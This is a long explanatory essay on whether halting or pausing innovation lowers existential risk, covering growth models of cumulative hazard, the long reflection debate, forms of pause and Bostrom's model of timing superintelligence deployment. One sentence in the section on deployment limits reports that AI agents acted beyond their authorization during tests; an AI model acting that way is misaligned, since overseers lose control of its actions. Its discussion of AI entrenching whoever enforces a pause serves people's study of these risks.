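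New knowledge could still change how much harm any natural event does, for instance by letting people deflect an asteroid. A stagnant civilization would gain no new knowledge, so the past rate would be a better guide to its future than to ours. Deutsch makes a similar point to Walker when he says that people in a static society can make predictions as long as the society survives. His objection is therefore weakest against estimates of the natural danger of stopping and strongest against estimates of the danger from future discoveries.

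## What growth models say about stopping, pausing and accelerating

Forecasters can estimate the probability of each danger separately, but a civilization deciding whether to stop innovating also needs to know how the dangers add up over time and how the total changes with the speed of progress. Economists use growth models to study this. They have no better evidence about the individual probabilities than anyone else, but the models help them identify which probabilities matter most.

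### Why faster progress can mean less exposure

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a case in which the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. *A* covers everything people can do, which might include both engineering a virus and detecting one. The hazard rises if new discoveries endanger people on balance and falls if they protect them. The probability of surviving indefinitely is $e^{-X}$, where *X* is the cumulative risk.

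We would normally add up this risk year by year. But if technology keeps advancing, civilization passes through every level exactly once, so we can also add it up level by level:

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of progress, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level. A dangerous stage of technology that lasts 50 years and carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If people make the same discoveries in the same order but twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and adds only 0.05.

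In this model, speeding up progress can't do harm over an unlimited future, because people would eventually reach the more dangerous levels anyway. If cumulative risk is finite, faster progress lowers it, and if it is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Faster progress might still alarm the people living through it, because they would reach those levels sooner and see the annual hazard rise.

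A civilization that stops advancing for good faces the same hazard every year, so it cannot survive indefinitely. Returning to an earlier stage would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

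Permanently faster growth can make survival possible when slower growth would not. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount every century, the hazard falls to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting value, and its sum over all future centuries is infinite. If technology doubles every century, the hazard falls to a half, a quarter and then an eighth, and the sum is finite.

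### Why richer societies might pay for safety

Nothing in the model so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Aschenbrenner's explanation, in *The Risks of Stagnation*, is what economists call a wealth effect. People struggling to make a living can't pay much attention to anything else, but as they grow richer they care more about the environment and risks to life.

To model it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that society consumes a fraction *x* of what its technology could provide, and gives up the rest for safety. It might pay for pandemic detection, for example, or forbid a profitable but risky industrial process. Consumption is then $C = Ax$, and the hazard rate is

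$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale. They assume that α is positive, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless society gives up more for safety. They also assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society that held its consumption constant and put every further gain into safety would become safer over time. If that were not true, people could survive indefinitely only by reducing their consumption towards nothing.

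The strength of the wealth effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people. Above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before. Once society has begun to pay for safety, the best policy balances the benefit of slightly more consumption against the extra danger to the future:

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,V$$

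*V* is the value of civilization's future. When γ is above 1, *V* eventually levels off, because consumption alone can only improve life up to a limit. The hazard then has to fall as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, for example, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard.

As a result, the hazard first rises and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from a similar pattern that some economists have found in pollution. While people are poor, they adopt risky technologies as they arrive. Once they are richer, they have more to lose and can give up consumption more easily, so they pay for protection. This can happen even if the planner in the model cares little about the distant future.

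Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, and most macroeconomic estimates suggest that it is. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Faster growth could then make it happen sooner, because a civilization that stopped at a primitive but very safe level might last longer on average than one that grew quickly.

In their main simulation, technology improves by 2 per cent a year and γ is 1.5. They set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and chose the other values so that the hazard peaks in about 25 years. With these values, the probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. After the peak, the hazard falls slowly, in the long run by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

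A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. A civilization that stopped today and stayed at 0.1 per cent a year would pass that total after about 430 years, and by then stopping would have become the more dangerous choice. For the first few decades, however, the halted civilization would be safer, because the hazard on the growing path climbs above 0.1 per cent before it falls. A reader whose comment appears in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* called this "climbing the risk mountain" and suggested that stagnation might be better if the peak were high enough. In the model, that could easily be right over a century, but it is wrong over an unlimited future if the risk falls low enough after the peak.

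Short changes in the pace of technology make little difference to the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's hazard rate would lower it by about the same amount.

In the model, persuading people to care more about later generations also raises spending on safety, as growth does, because a society that discounts the future less behaves much like a richer one. The argument for faster growth does not support avoiding regulation, since growth helps largely by making society willing to regulate severely sooner.

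### When the danger comes from making discoveries

In Bostrom's urn, unlike in the wealth model, the danger comes from discovering a technology rather than from having it. The economist Charles Jones modelled this danger in *Life and Growth* (2016). In his "Russian roulette" model, each advance makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. The speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, so ten advances are equally dangerous whether people make them in a decade or a century.

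In 2019, Aschenbrenner announced the first draft of his model in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One reader compared the two kinds of risk to travelling through rain. In ordinary rain, a runner gets less wet than a walker because less rain falls during the journey. If the drops hung motionless in the air, both would hit the same number and could avoid them only by staying at home.

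Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize Jones's model by letting the annual hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The risk incurred at each level of technology is then proportional to

$$\dot A^{\,\zeta - 1}$$

Jones's case is ζ = 1, where the speed of progress does not affect the total risk. If ζ is less than 1, running two experiments at once is safer than running them one after the other, so faster progress lowers the total risk. If ζ is greater than 1, running them at once is more dangerous, perhaps because people cannot learn from one before starting the other.

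A good policy response can make faster progress safer here too. In the same model, when a society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is less than $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$. With the simulation's values, the policy response raises the threshold from 1 to 5. The threshold rises because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, costs the same whether ten laboratories are working or twenty. The advantage disappears for measures such as protective equipment, which each laboratory needs separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore claim only that policy can change the effect of speed, not that it usually makes speed safe.

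If discovery were the only source of danger, the safest choice would be to stop completely. What rules this out is the danger that people already live with. A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose that existing conditions carry a hazard of *s* a year, and that discovery adds $c g^2$ a year when technology grows at rate *g*. The risk for each unit of progress is

$$\frac{s}{g} + c\,g$$

The first term is the cost of lingering and the second is the cost of haste. Their sum is lowest at

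$$g^* = \sqrt{s/c}$$

which is above zero whenever *s* is. If existing conditions and discovery each contribute 0.1 per cent a year at 2 per cent growth, then 2 per cent is the safest rate. If existing conditions were four times as dangerous, the safest rate would be 4 per cent. But if the only existing danger were natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be about 0.07 per cent, which is close to standing still. The argument for rapid growth therefore depends heavily on how dangerous existing technology is.

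The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to give up some growth to be safer. 2PM reads the paper as showing that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but in the simple case above, it is safer whenever growth is faster than $g^*$, and nobody knows what $g^*$ is.

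Jones asks instead how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In his Russian roulette model, if γ is above 1, there is a level of technology at which it is best to stop, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, even infinite consumption would make life only one and a half times as valuable as it is now. People should therefore refuse any gamble with more than a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone, however rich it would make them if they survived.

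According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, Jones's later paper on AI similarly concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, but allows an exception if AI helped people live longer, since that would offset some of the deaths it risked. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a planner with γ above 1 would tolerate very little extinction risk, whatever the gain in growth.

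### Pausing science for a year

The economist Matt Clancy combines these considerations with forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He asks what would happen if all science stopped for one year. In his model, science raises incomes and lengthens lives, and he estimates these benefits from historical trends. But new biological capabilities may also allow people to cause worse and more frequent pandemics, and he estimates that danger from the forecasts of superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. A one-year pause would delay both the benefits and the dangerous capabilities.

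Clancy finds that science remains strongly beneficial even after he subtracts the forecast deaths, if he leaves out the possibility that a pandemic ends civilization. When he includes that possibility, whether science is beneficial depends on whose forecasts he uses and how much he values the distant future.

The median expert gave engineered pathogens a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01 per cent. If we spread each risk evenly over the period, a year without it would save about a million lives on average by the experts' forecast and about 10,000 by the superforecasters'. Both figures count only people alive today. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes them far larger, and even the superforecasters' small risk could then outweigh a year of medical and economic progress.

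Clancy considers whether to speed science up, a narrower practical question than whether to halt it. He suggests that someone who found the risks too high would put money and effort into other goals, and would not need to slow science down. His calculation treats science as a whole, so it does not show whether a government should restrict a few dangerous kinds of experiment.

### How acceleration could still be fatal

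The reassuring results about speed apply only if every technology accelerates equally, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of what happens otherwise. They multiply a dangerous technology, which grows over time, by a safety factor that improves at a fixed pace:

$$\delta_t = A_t\,(1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k$$

If *k* is below 1, safety improves fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If people speed up the dangerous technology so that *k* is above 1, but safety improves no faster than before, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely falls to zero.

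With time measured in centuries and an initial hazard of 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 per cent at *k* = 0.5 and zero at *k* = 1.5. The difference would be much less obvious to people at the time, because the chance of a catastrophe over the first thousand years would be about 1.4 per cent on the slower path and 4.5 per cent on the faster one.

This limits what the model can show about any single technology. Accelerating AI alone is not the balanced acceleration that the model studies, although Faster, Please! cites the model to support the view that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". In a related criticism, the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, so people can choose its speed but not its direction. In Gan's model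 of an AI company, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, but the example shows that a civilization can become safer without changing its overall pace, which is also the aim of differential technological development.

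The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will ever fall as far as the optimistic case requires. Many writers claim that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will give way to lasting safety, but he argued in 2022 that they had mostly asserted this without a strong defence. He also objected to the first version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which danger came from producing too many consumer goods. Consuming less might help with climate change, but it would do little about an engineered virus, which someone can make in a small laboratory whether their society is rich or poor.

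Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer version, where danger comes from the level of technology, avoids this criticism. It lets society forbid a dangerous use of a technology instead of merely consuming less, but a ban works only if people obey it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and metal, society might be unable to afford enough spending on safety, in which case the assumption that β is greater than α would be false. The model therefore assumes that safety can keep up with danger at a price society can pay, but provides no evidence for this. Much of the disagreement between Deutsch and Bostrom is about whether that assumption is true.

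The wealth effect can increase the incentive to pay for safety, but high risk can reduce it. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that high risk makes future centuries less valuable in expectation, because people are less likely to reach them. In the growth model, a planner who expects catastrophe soon therefore has less to protect and gives up less for safety.

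Real governments also fall short of the model's ideal planner. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is too low for their purposes because it leaves out the cost of regulation. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people with an ordinary concern for the future. Protection against global catastrophe is a public good, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. One reader of the 2019 forum post worried that competition between states could overturn the conclusion. If states spend their new wealth on an arms race, for instance, growth might lead to more weapons without improving safety.

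Other readers of the post objected to its timescale. In the model, the benefits of growth build up over centuries, but if advanced AI arrives within 50 or 100 years and settles humanity's future, most of those benefits will come too late. A different growth rate could compress the whole curve into decades, but it would still leave open whether safety improves before or after AI settles humanity's future.

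### What a limited pause would cost

The theorem against permanent stagnation doesn't tell us whether a pause of fixed length is worthwhile. Suppose a civilization can make a dangerous discovery now, with a probability *p* of catastrophe, or wait *T* years and then make it with a lower probability *q*. While it waits, it faces a hazard of δ a year. If the discovery would bring lasting safety, waiting improves the chance of survival when

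$$e^{-\delta T}(1 - q) > 1 - p$$

The left side is the chance of surviving both the wait and the discovery that follows. Suppose the discovery has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the pause lasts 100 years. If the only danger during the pause is natural extinction, at the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, *q* only has to fall below 9.99 per cent, so almost any useful preparation would justify the wait. If existing weapons and pathogens add up to a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, *q* has to fall below about 0.5 per cent, so people would have to remove roughly 95 per cent of the discovery's danger to break even.

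The table gives the highest value of *q* at which a pause is worthwhile, again starting from 10 per cent. The last column gives the longest pause that would be worthwhile if it made the discovery perfectly safe.

| Hazard during the pause | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Longest useful pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 9.999% | 9.99% | 9.9% | about 92,000 years |
| 0.001% a year | 9.99% | 9.9% | 9.1% | about 10,500 years |
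| 0.05% a year | 9.5% | 5.4% | never worthwhile | about 210 years |
| 0.1% a year | 9.1% | 0.5% | never worthwhile | about 105 years |

The longest useful pause is shorter when the discovery is safer. If *p* were 1 per cent instead of 10, it would be about ten years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

The main danger of waiting may therefore come from existing technology rather than nature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural extinction out of their calculations and say that including it would only strengthen their results. They warn that a stagnant civilization could be destroyed by weapons it already knew about and kept, whereas Deutsch's stagnant civilization dies because it never learned to deal with something it did not foresee.

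The risk added by a pause depends on which outcome we count. The figure of 0.1 per cent a year is an assumption, and for extinction it may be much too high. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, or about 0.001 per cent a year. This is the second row of the table, where a hundred-year pause adds little risk. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave nuclear war a probability of about 4 per cent by 2100, or roughly 0.05 per cent a year. This is the third row, where a hundred-year pause has to remove nearly half of the discovery's danger. Nuclear war is about five times as likely as all natural causes together to cause an existential catastrophe on Ord's figures, and about four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity on the superforecasters' figures. The comparison is valid only if the two probabilities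 *p* and *q* refer to the same outcome as δ.

Two people discussing the 2019 forum post disagreed about how much danger a halt would leave. One started from Ord's figures for the coming century and removed the risk from AI and unforeseen dangers, along with some or all of the risk from engineered pandemics. This left a risk of between 0.3 and 4 per cent. The other replied that most of Ord's total comes from technologies that people have yet to develop. If today's hazard were 1 per cent per century, he guessed, most of it would come from existing nuclear weapons, an unstable climate and similar sources, so a halt would lower it only to about 0.8 per cent. But he was comparing a halt with today's hazard, which may rise a great deal over the century if innovation continues. On his own numbers, stopping would mean a 0.8 per cent risk over the next hundred years, while continuing would mean something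 closer to Ord's 1 in 6. He was right that a risk of 0.8 per cent per century would eventually be fatal, but on average that would take more than 12,000 years.

The inequality is also too hard on pauses in some cases, because it assumes that making the discovery ends the existing hazard. A new medicine would do nothing about nuclear warheads, and people would face them for the next hundred years whether they paused or not. If the hazard after the discovery is δ′, only the difference counts as a cost of waiting:

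$$e^{-(\delta - \delta')T}(1 - q) > 1 - p$$

If the discovery leaves the existing hazard unchanged, the exponential equals 1 and any reduction in *q* is worth waiting for. Waiting adds much risk only when the discovery would make people much safer from the dangers they already face. This may be true of very advanced AI, for instance, but is unlikely for most inventions.

People could also make themselves safer during the pause by dismantling warheads or improving disease monitoring with existing technology. If the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year but falls by 3 per cent every year, it adds up to about 0.03 over a century instead of 0.1, and *q* has to fall only to about 7 per cent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in a model of restraint in AI development. In the model, a pause stops the danger from taking new steps, while the danger from existing systems shrinks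 as safety research accumulates. A year of that research cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds in the paper's main scenario.

That assumption about research largely determines the result. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year behind schedule. In this scenario, the delay can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the paper's central assumption. If it is much less productive, the same delay reduces the probability by far less. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger, so nobody knows how far *q* would fall during a pause.

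## What each argument implies for a pause after advanced AI

Growth models mostly treat a pause as a delay before a dangerous discovery. Some philosophers have proposed a much longer pause after humanity has survived the arrival of advanced AI and other dangerous technologies. They think people should then take their time before doing anything they can't undo.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes a three-stage plan. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then spends a long reflection working out what is valuable. Only after that reflection, it pursues its potential, for example by settling other star systems. A mistake at that last stage could waste most of the future, so Ord thinks that even a long delay to avoid one would lose little by comparison.

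Proponents suggest very different lengths. Ord proposed "centuries (or more)" and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years, both as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested tens of thousands of years. Its definition of the long reflection, which Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, allows for people to improve their mental abilities to help them decide.

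A longer reflection has to begin in a safer world. If the natural extinction rate were as high as the tightest survival bound allows, extinction from natural causes would be very unlikely within a few centuries but more likely than not within a million years. Keeping the extinction risk over a million years to 1 per cent would require a total hazard of about 1 in 100 million a year. At the average rate Cassidy and Mani estimate, people would also have to live through about sixty supereruptions in that time. A reflection of a few centuries could probably rely on the defences people had at the start, but one of a million years would need far better defences than any we have now.

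Ord does not ask for innovation to stop. In his account, most people could take little interest in the reflection and get on with other things, including science, as long as nobody took an irreversible step.

MacAskill warns against stopping too early. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes. She will tire and fall if she stays where she is, and she will be safe only at the top. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no good replacement. He worries that progress could stall at a worse point later, when engineered pathogens are easy to make but good defences don't yet exist.

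This fits his support for a long reflection, which begins at the top of the cliff. But people may struggle to tell when they have reached the top, because new technologies have no long safety record.

### Hanson's objection and the replies

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post, quotes Hanson's objection that a long reflection would need a world government and might never end. He argues that many small choices by separate people tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades can add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Cars changed cities this way, although nobody chose the overall result. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, because almost any ordinary activity can contribute to them.

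He also expects that people living through the pause would get used to a static world, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, so the regime "could continue forever".

One reader of the forum post replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those irreversible even in principle. Another answered that with unlimited resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible, so that rule would forbid very little. Proponents could instead propose banning a few specific acts, such as launching self-replicating spacecraft that nobody could ever catch. An authority could watch for those launches without controlling how people work or bring up their children. Values might still drift during the reflection, which would defeat part of its purpose, but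 a ban this narrow avoids most of what Hanson fears.

Ord's reflection starts only when existential risk is already low. As one reader pointed out, it can't help people overcome most of the dangers they can now foresee, because they must do that before it can start. Other readers thought that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction caused by AI, which is true but irrelevant for the same reason.

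Self-interest would make some bans very hard to maintain. One reader doubted that people would fund Alzheimer's research but spend millennia forbidding anything that extended life beyond 120 years while they decided whether they wanted an ageless society. Bans on expensive projects that don't obviously benefit anyone alive would be easier to maintain.

MacAskill accepts part of Hanson's criticism. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent. He thinks a full long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal that people can try to approach.

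### Three kinds of pause

A post-AI pause, whether for a long reflection or another purpose, could take at least three forms. In a full halt, all research stops. In a selective pause, people stop only dangerous lines of research. Under a deployment limit, research continues but people restrict the use of its results.

| Pause | Natural threats | Existing weapons | New black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
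| Full halt | Defences stop improving, while microbes keep evolving | Weapons remain, and safeguards improve only through existing methods | None if everyone complies |
| Selective pause | Defences keep improving | Weapons remain, but research can improve safeguards | Fewer, but nobody can ban what nobody has foreseen |
| Deployment limit | New defences exist, but people may not be allowed to use them | Weapons remain, but new safeguards need permission | People still make the discoveries, and some are dangerous even without wide use |

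The dangers people already face would still change during a full halt. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, criticizes the assumption that society will stay the same if technology does, an error it says the writer Lewis Anslow identified. If AI progress stopped today, for example, people would still find new uses for existing systems, including spreading disinformation and automating jobs. During a halt to all research, more governments could learn to enrich uranium, and more people could learn to assemble a virus from published methods. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard stays constant when technology does, but in a real halt it might rise as dangerous skills spread, or fall as governments dismantled warheads.

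The post presents stopping and continuing as a choice between two sets of risks, and does not conclude that stopping is worse. It leaves open whether people should accelerate, develop technologies selectively or "shut it all down".

Its main historical example is selective restraint of nuclear power. Opponents slowed its growth, but people still wanted more electricity, so power companies burned more coal. Anyone who bans a technology therefore needs to consider what people will use instead.

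A selective pause would preserve most of the protective research that Deutsch cares about, but it works only against dangers that people can see coming. Regulators could ban mirror bacteria because scientists recognized the danger in advance, but they could not have banned a simple method of making nuclear explosions before anyone suspected it existed. A full halt would prevent both discoveries, which is its main advantage over a selective pause, but it would also prevent protective ones.

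How well a deployment limit works depends on the type of vulnerability. It would work well against Bostrom's "worse global warming", where the damage comes from millions of people using a technology. It would not prevent a laboratory experiment from destroying the world by accident, and it would do little about "easy nukes", since anyone who read the result could use it. Declining to release an advanced AI system might not be enough to contain it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents had acted beyond their authorization during tests, which is evidence that governance has to cover systems inside the laboratory as well as those on sale.

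A deployment limit would also need exceptions for defences, because a vaccine cannot protect anyone until a factory makes it, and a spacecraft that exists only as a design could not stop a comet due in six months. Officials would have to decide which products were defensive, sometimes within days, even though some, such as machines that synthesize DNA, are useful to both vaccine developers and attackers.

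### What Deutsch and Bostrom would each require

Deutsch would presumably reject a general halt, but his argument implies three conditions for surviving one. People would have to be free to criticize the pause, or they might not notice that it was failing. They would need to continue research on defences, because some threats come with too little warning to restart that research in time. They would also need to be able to end the pause, which means keeping laboratories, skills and a legal way to end it.

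Bostrom's argument implies that somebody must be able to enforce the pause, both against small groups and against any government that decided to resume dangerous work for military reasons.

The agreement would also have to last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, the risk of breakdown would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000 each year.

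These conditions conflict most directly over how the pause ends. An authority stable enough to last a thousand years would be very hard to remove if the pause turned out to be a mistake, but one that voters could easily abolish might not survive a bad election. If the pause expires every ten years unless governments renew it, it could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. If it instead continues until every government agrees to end it, a single government can keep it going forever. Deutsch's argument favours automatic expiry, and Bostrom's favours automatic continuation.

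The two arguments also conflict over whether to make the reasons for a ban public. Critics need to know why the research is dangerous to judge whether a ban is justified, but for some discoveries, explaining the danger would reveal most of what someone needs to cause the harm. Officials could show the evidence only to a few experts with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear secrets. Everyone else would have to trust those experts, and Deutsch thinks errors last longest when people cannot challenge them.

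The conflict is much milder when a danger depends on scarce materials or conspicuous equipment. Inspectors can count uranium centrifuges without reading anyone's letters or restricting debate about nuclear policy. As a dangerous technology gets cheaper, inspectors have to watch more people and more ordinary activities, and satisfying both Deutsch and Bostrom becomes harder.

### How advanced AI changes both arguments

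Advanced AI could make it much easier to restart research after a pause. AI systems could preserve the kind of practical knowledge that engineers lost with FOGBANK, and many copies could start studying a new pathogen on the day somebody detected it. This weakens Deutsch's case against a temporary halt, because a civilization with such systems would be less likely to forget how to innovate. Producing a vaccine or sending a spacecraft to an asteroid would still take time. The AI would also have to stay in working order throughout the pause, which a strict halt might not allow.

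Bostrom's warning, however, becomes more serious. If AI could find a defence in a week, it might find a weapon just as quickly, and an attacker would no longer need rare expertise. A secret project might also be harder to notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A project that relied on AI might need so few scientists that nobody would notice they had stopped publishing.

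AI could also entrench whoever enforced the pause. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse their orders, and the rulers eventually died. MacAskill points out that AI systems built to serve a ruler's values would not have to die. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years or more. Japan's restrictions ended when foreign warships arrived, but a worldwide regime would face no foreign power.

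AI might therefore make restarting innovation technically easy but politically impossible. Whether a restart happened would depend largely on who controlled the AI systems when the pause began, so it would be important to agree on how the pause could end before giving anyone the power to enforce it.

### Bostrom's model of when to deploy AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much shorter pause, between building an AI system with human-level or greater abilities and deploying it widely. He looks only at the interests of people already alive. He argues that for them, developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without it nearly all of them will die of ageing or illness within decades.

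His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. That is only the break-even point for expected years of life, and it depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure would fall to 33 per cent.

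The next version allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. If people launch at time *t*, their expected remaining years of life are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

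The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately if this is zero or less. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
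|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay before launching advanced AI is often short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Bostrom then adds a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after AI, and an aversion to risking one's remaining years. With his middle values for these three factors, an initial 50 per cent risk that AI kills everyone, falling by 10 per cent a year, justifies waiting 8.4 years and launching when the risk is about 21 per cent.

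He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then by 25 per cent over the next year, and more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk roughly in half, while another five years at 5 per cent a year would remove less than a quarter of what was left. If the system is five years away, the best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully.

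Safety tests can make the best pause longer or shorter. In one version, people don't know the initial risk and run a test each time research has reduced it by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. In the scenario where AI is five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years because people can launch as soon as the results are good enough.

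These results do not support Deutsch's claim that nature will destroy a stagnant civilization. In Bostrom's model, the harm from waiting is that individual people die, at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That is more than 20,000 times the tightest upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction, but civilization survives these deaths because new people replace the dead.

We can estimate how much this matters with a rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which is based on the survival of humanity instead of individual lives. Under this rule, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research improves the chance of survival by more than existing dangers reduce it. Suppose the initial risk from AI is 10 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch would end all other dangers.

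| Danger that makes waiting costly | Yearly hazard | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary individual deaths, as in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | none |
| Existing technology, on a high assumption | 0.1% | about 22 years |
| Nuclear war, on Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe | 0.001% | about 66 years |
| Natural extinction, at the tightest bound | 1 in 870,000 | about 87 years |

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should therefore be willing to wait much longer than someone who counts only the lives of existing people. Bostrom leaves the first perspective for later work, but he argued in 2003 that it could justify even very long delays if they lowered existential risk.

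In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply defended the paper as a study of one element in a more complicated moral view, while conceding that its perspective was not the correct one overall. Even someone who cares only about people now alive might reject the result, because many people now alive want humanity to continue after they die.

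Bostrom's model gives more support to a long pause once ageing no longer kills people. If AI were available now with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 18 years if medicine had already reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400. With a weaker preference for earlier benefits, it would be nearly 34 years. If a successful AI transition cured ageing, the main reason for haste in his model would no longer apply to people considering a long reflection.

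Bostrom warns that pauses can go wrong in practice. Work might move to secret military projects, or computer hardware might keep improving and cause a sudden jump in AI when the pause ends. A pause could also become permanent by accident. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation may postpone the launch.

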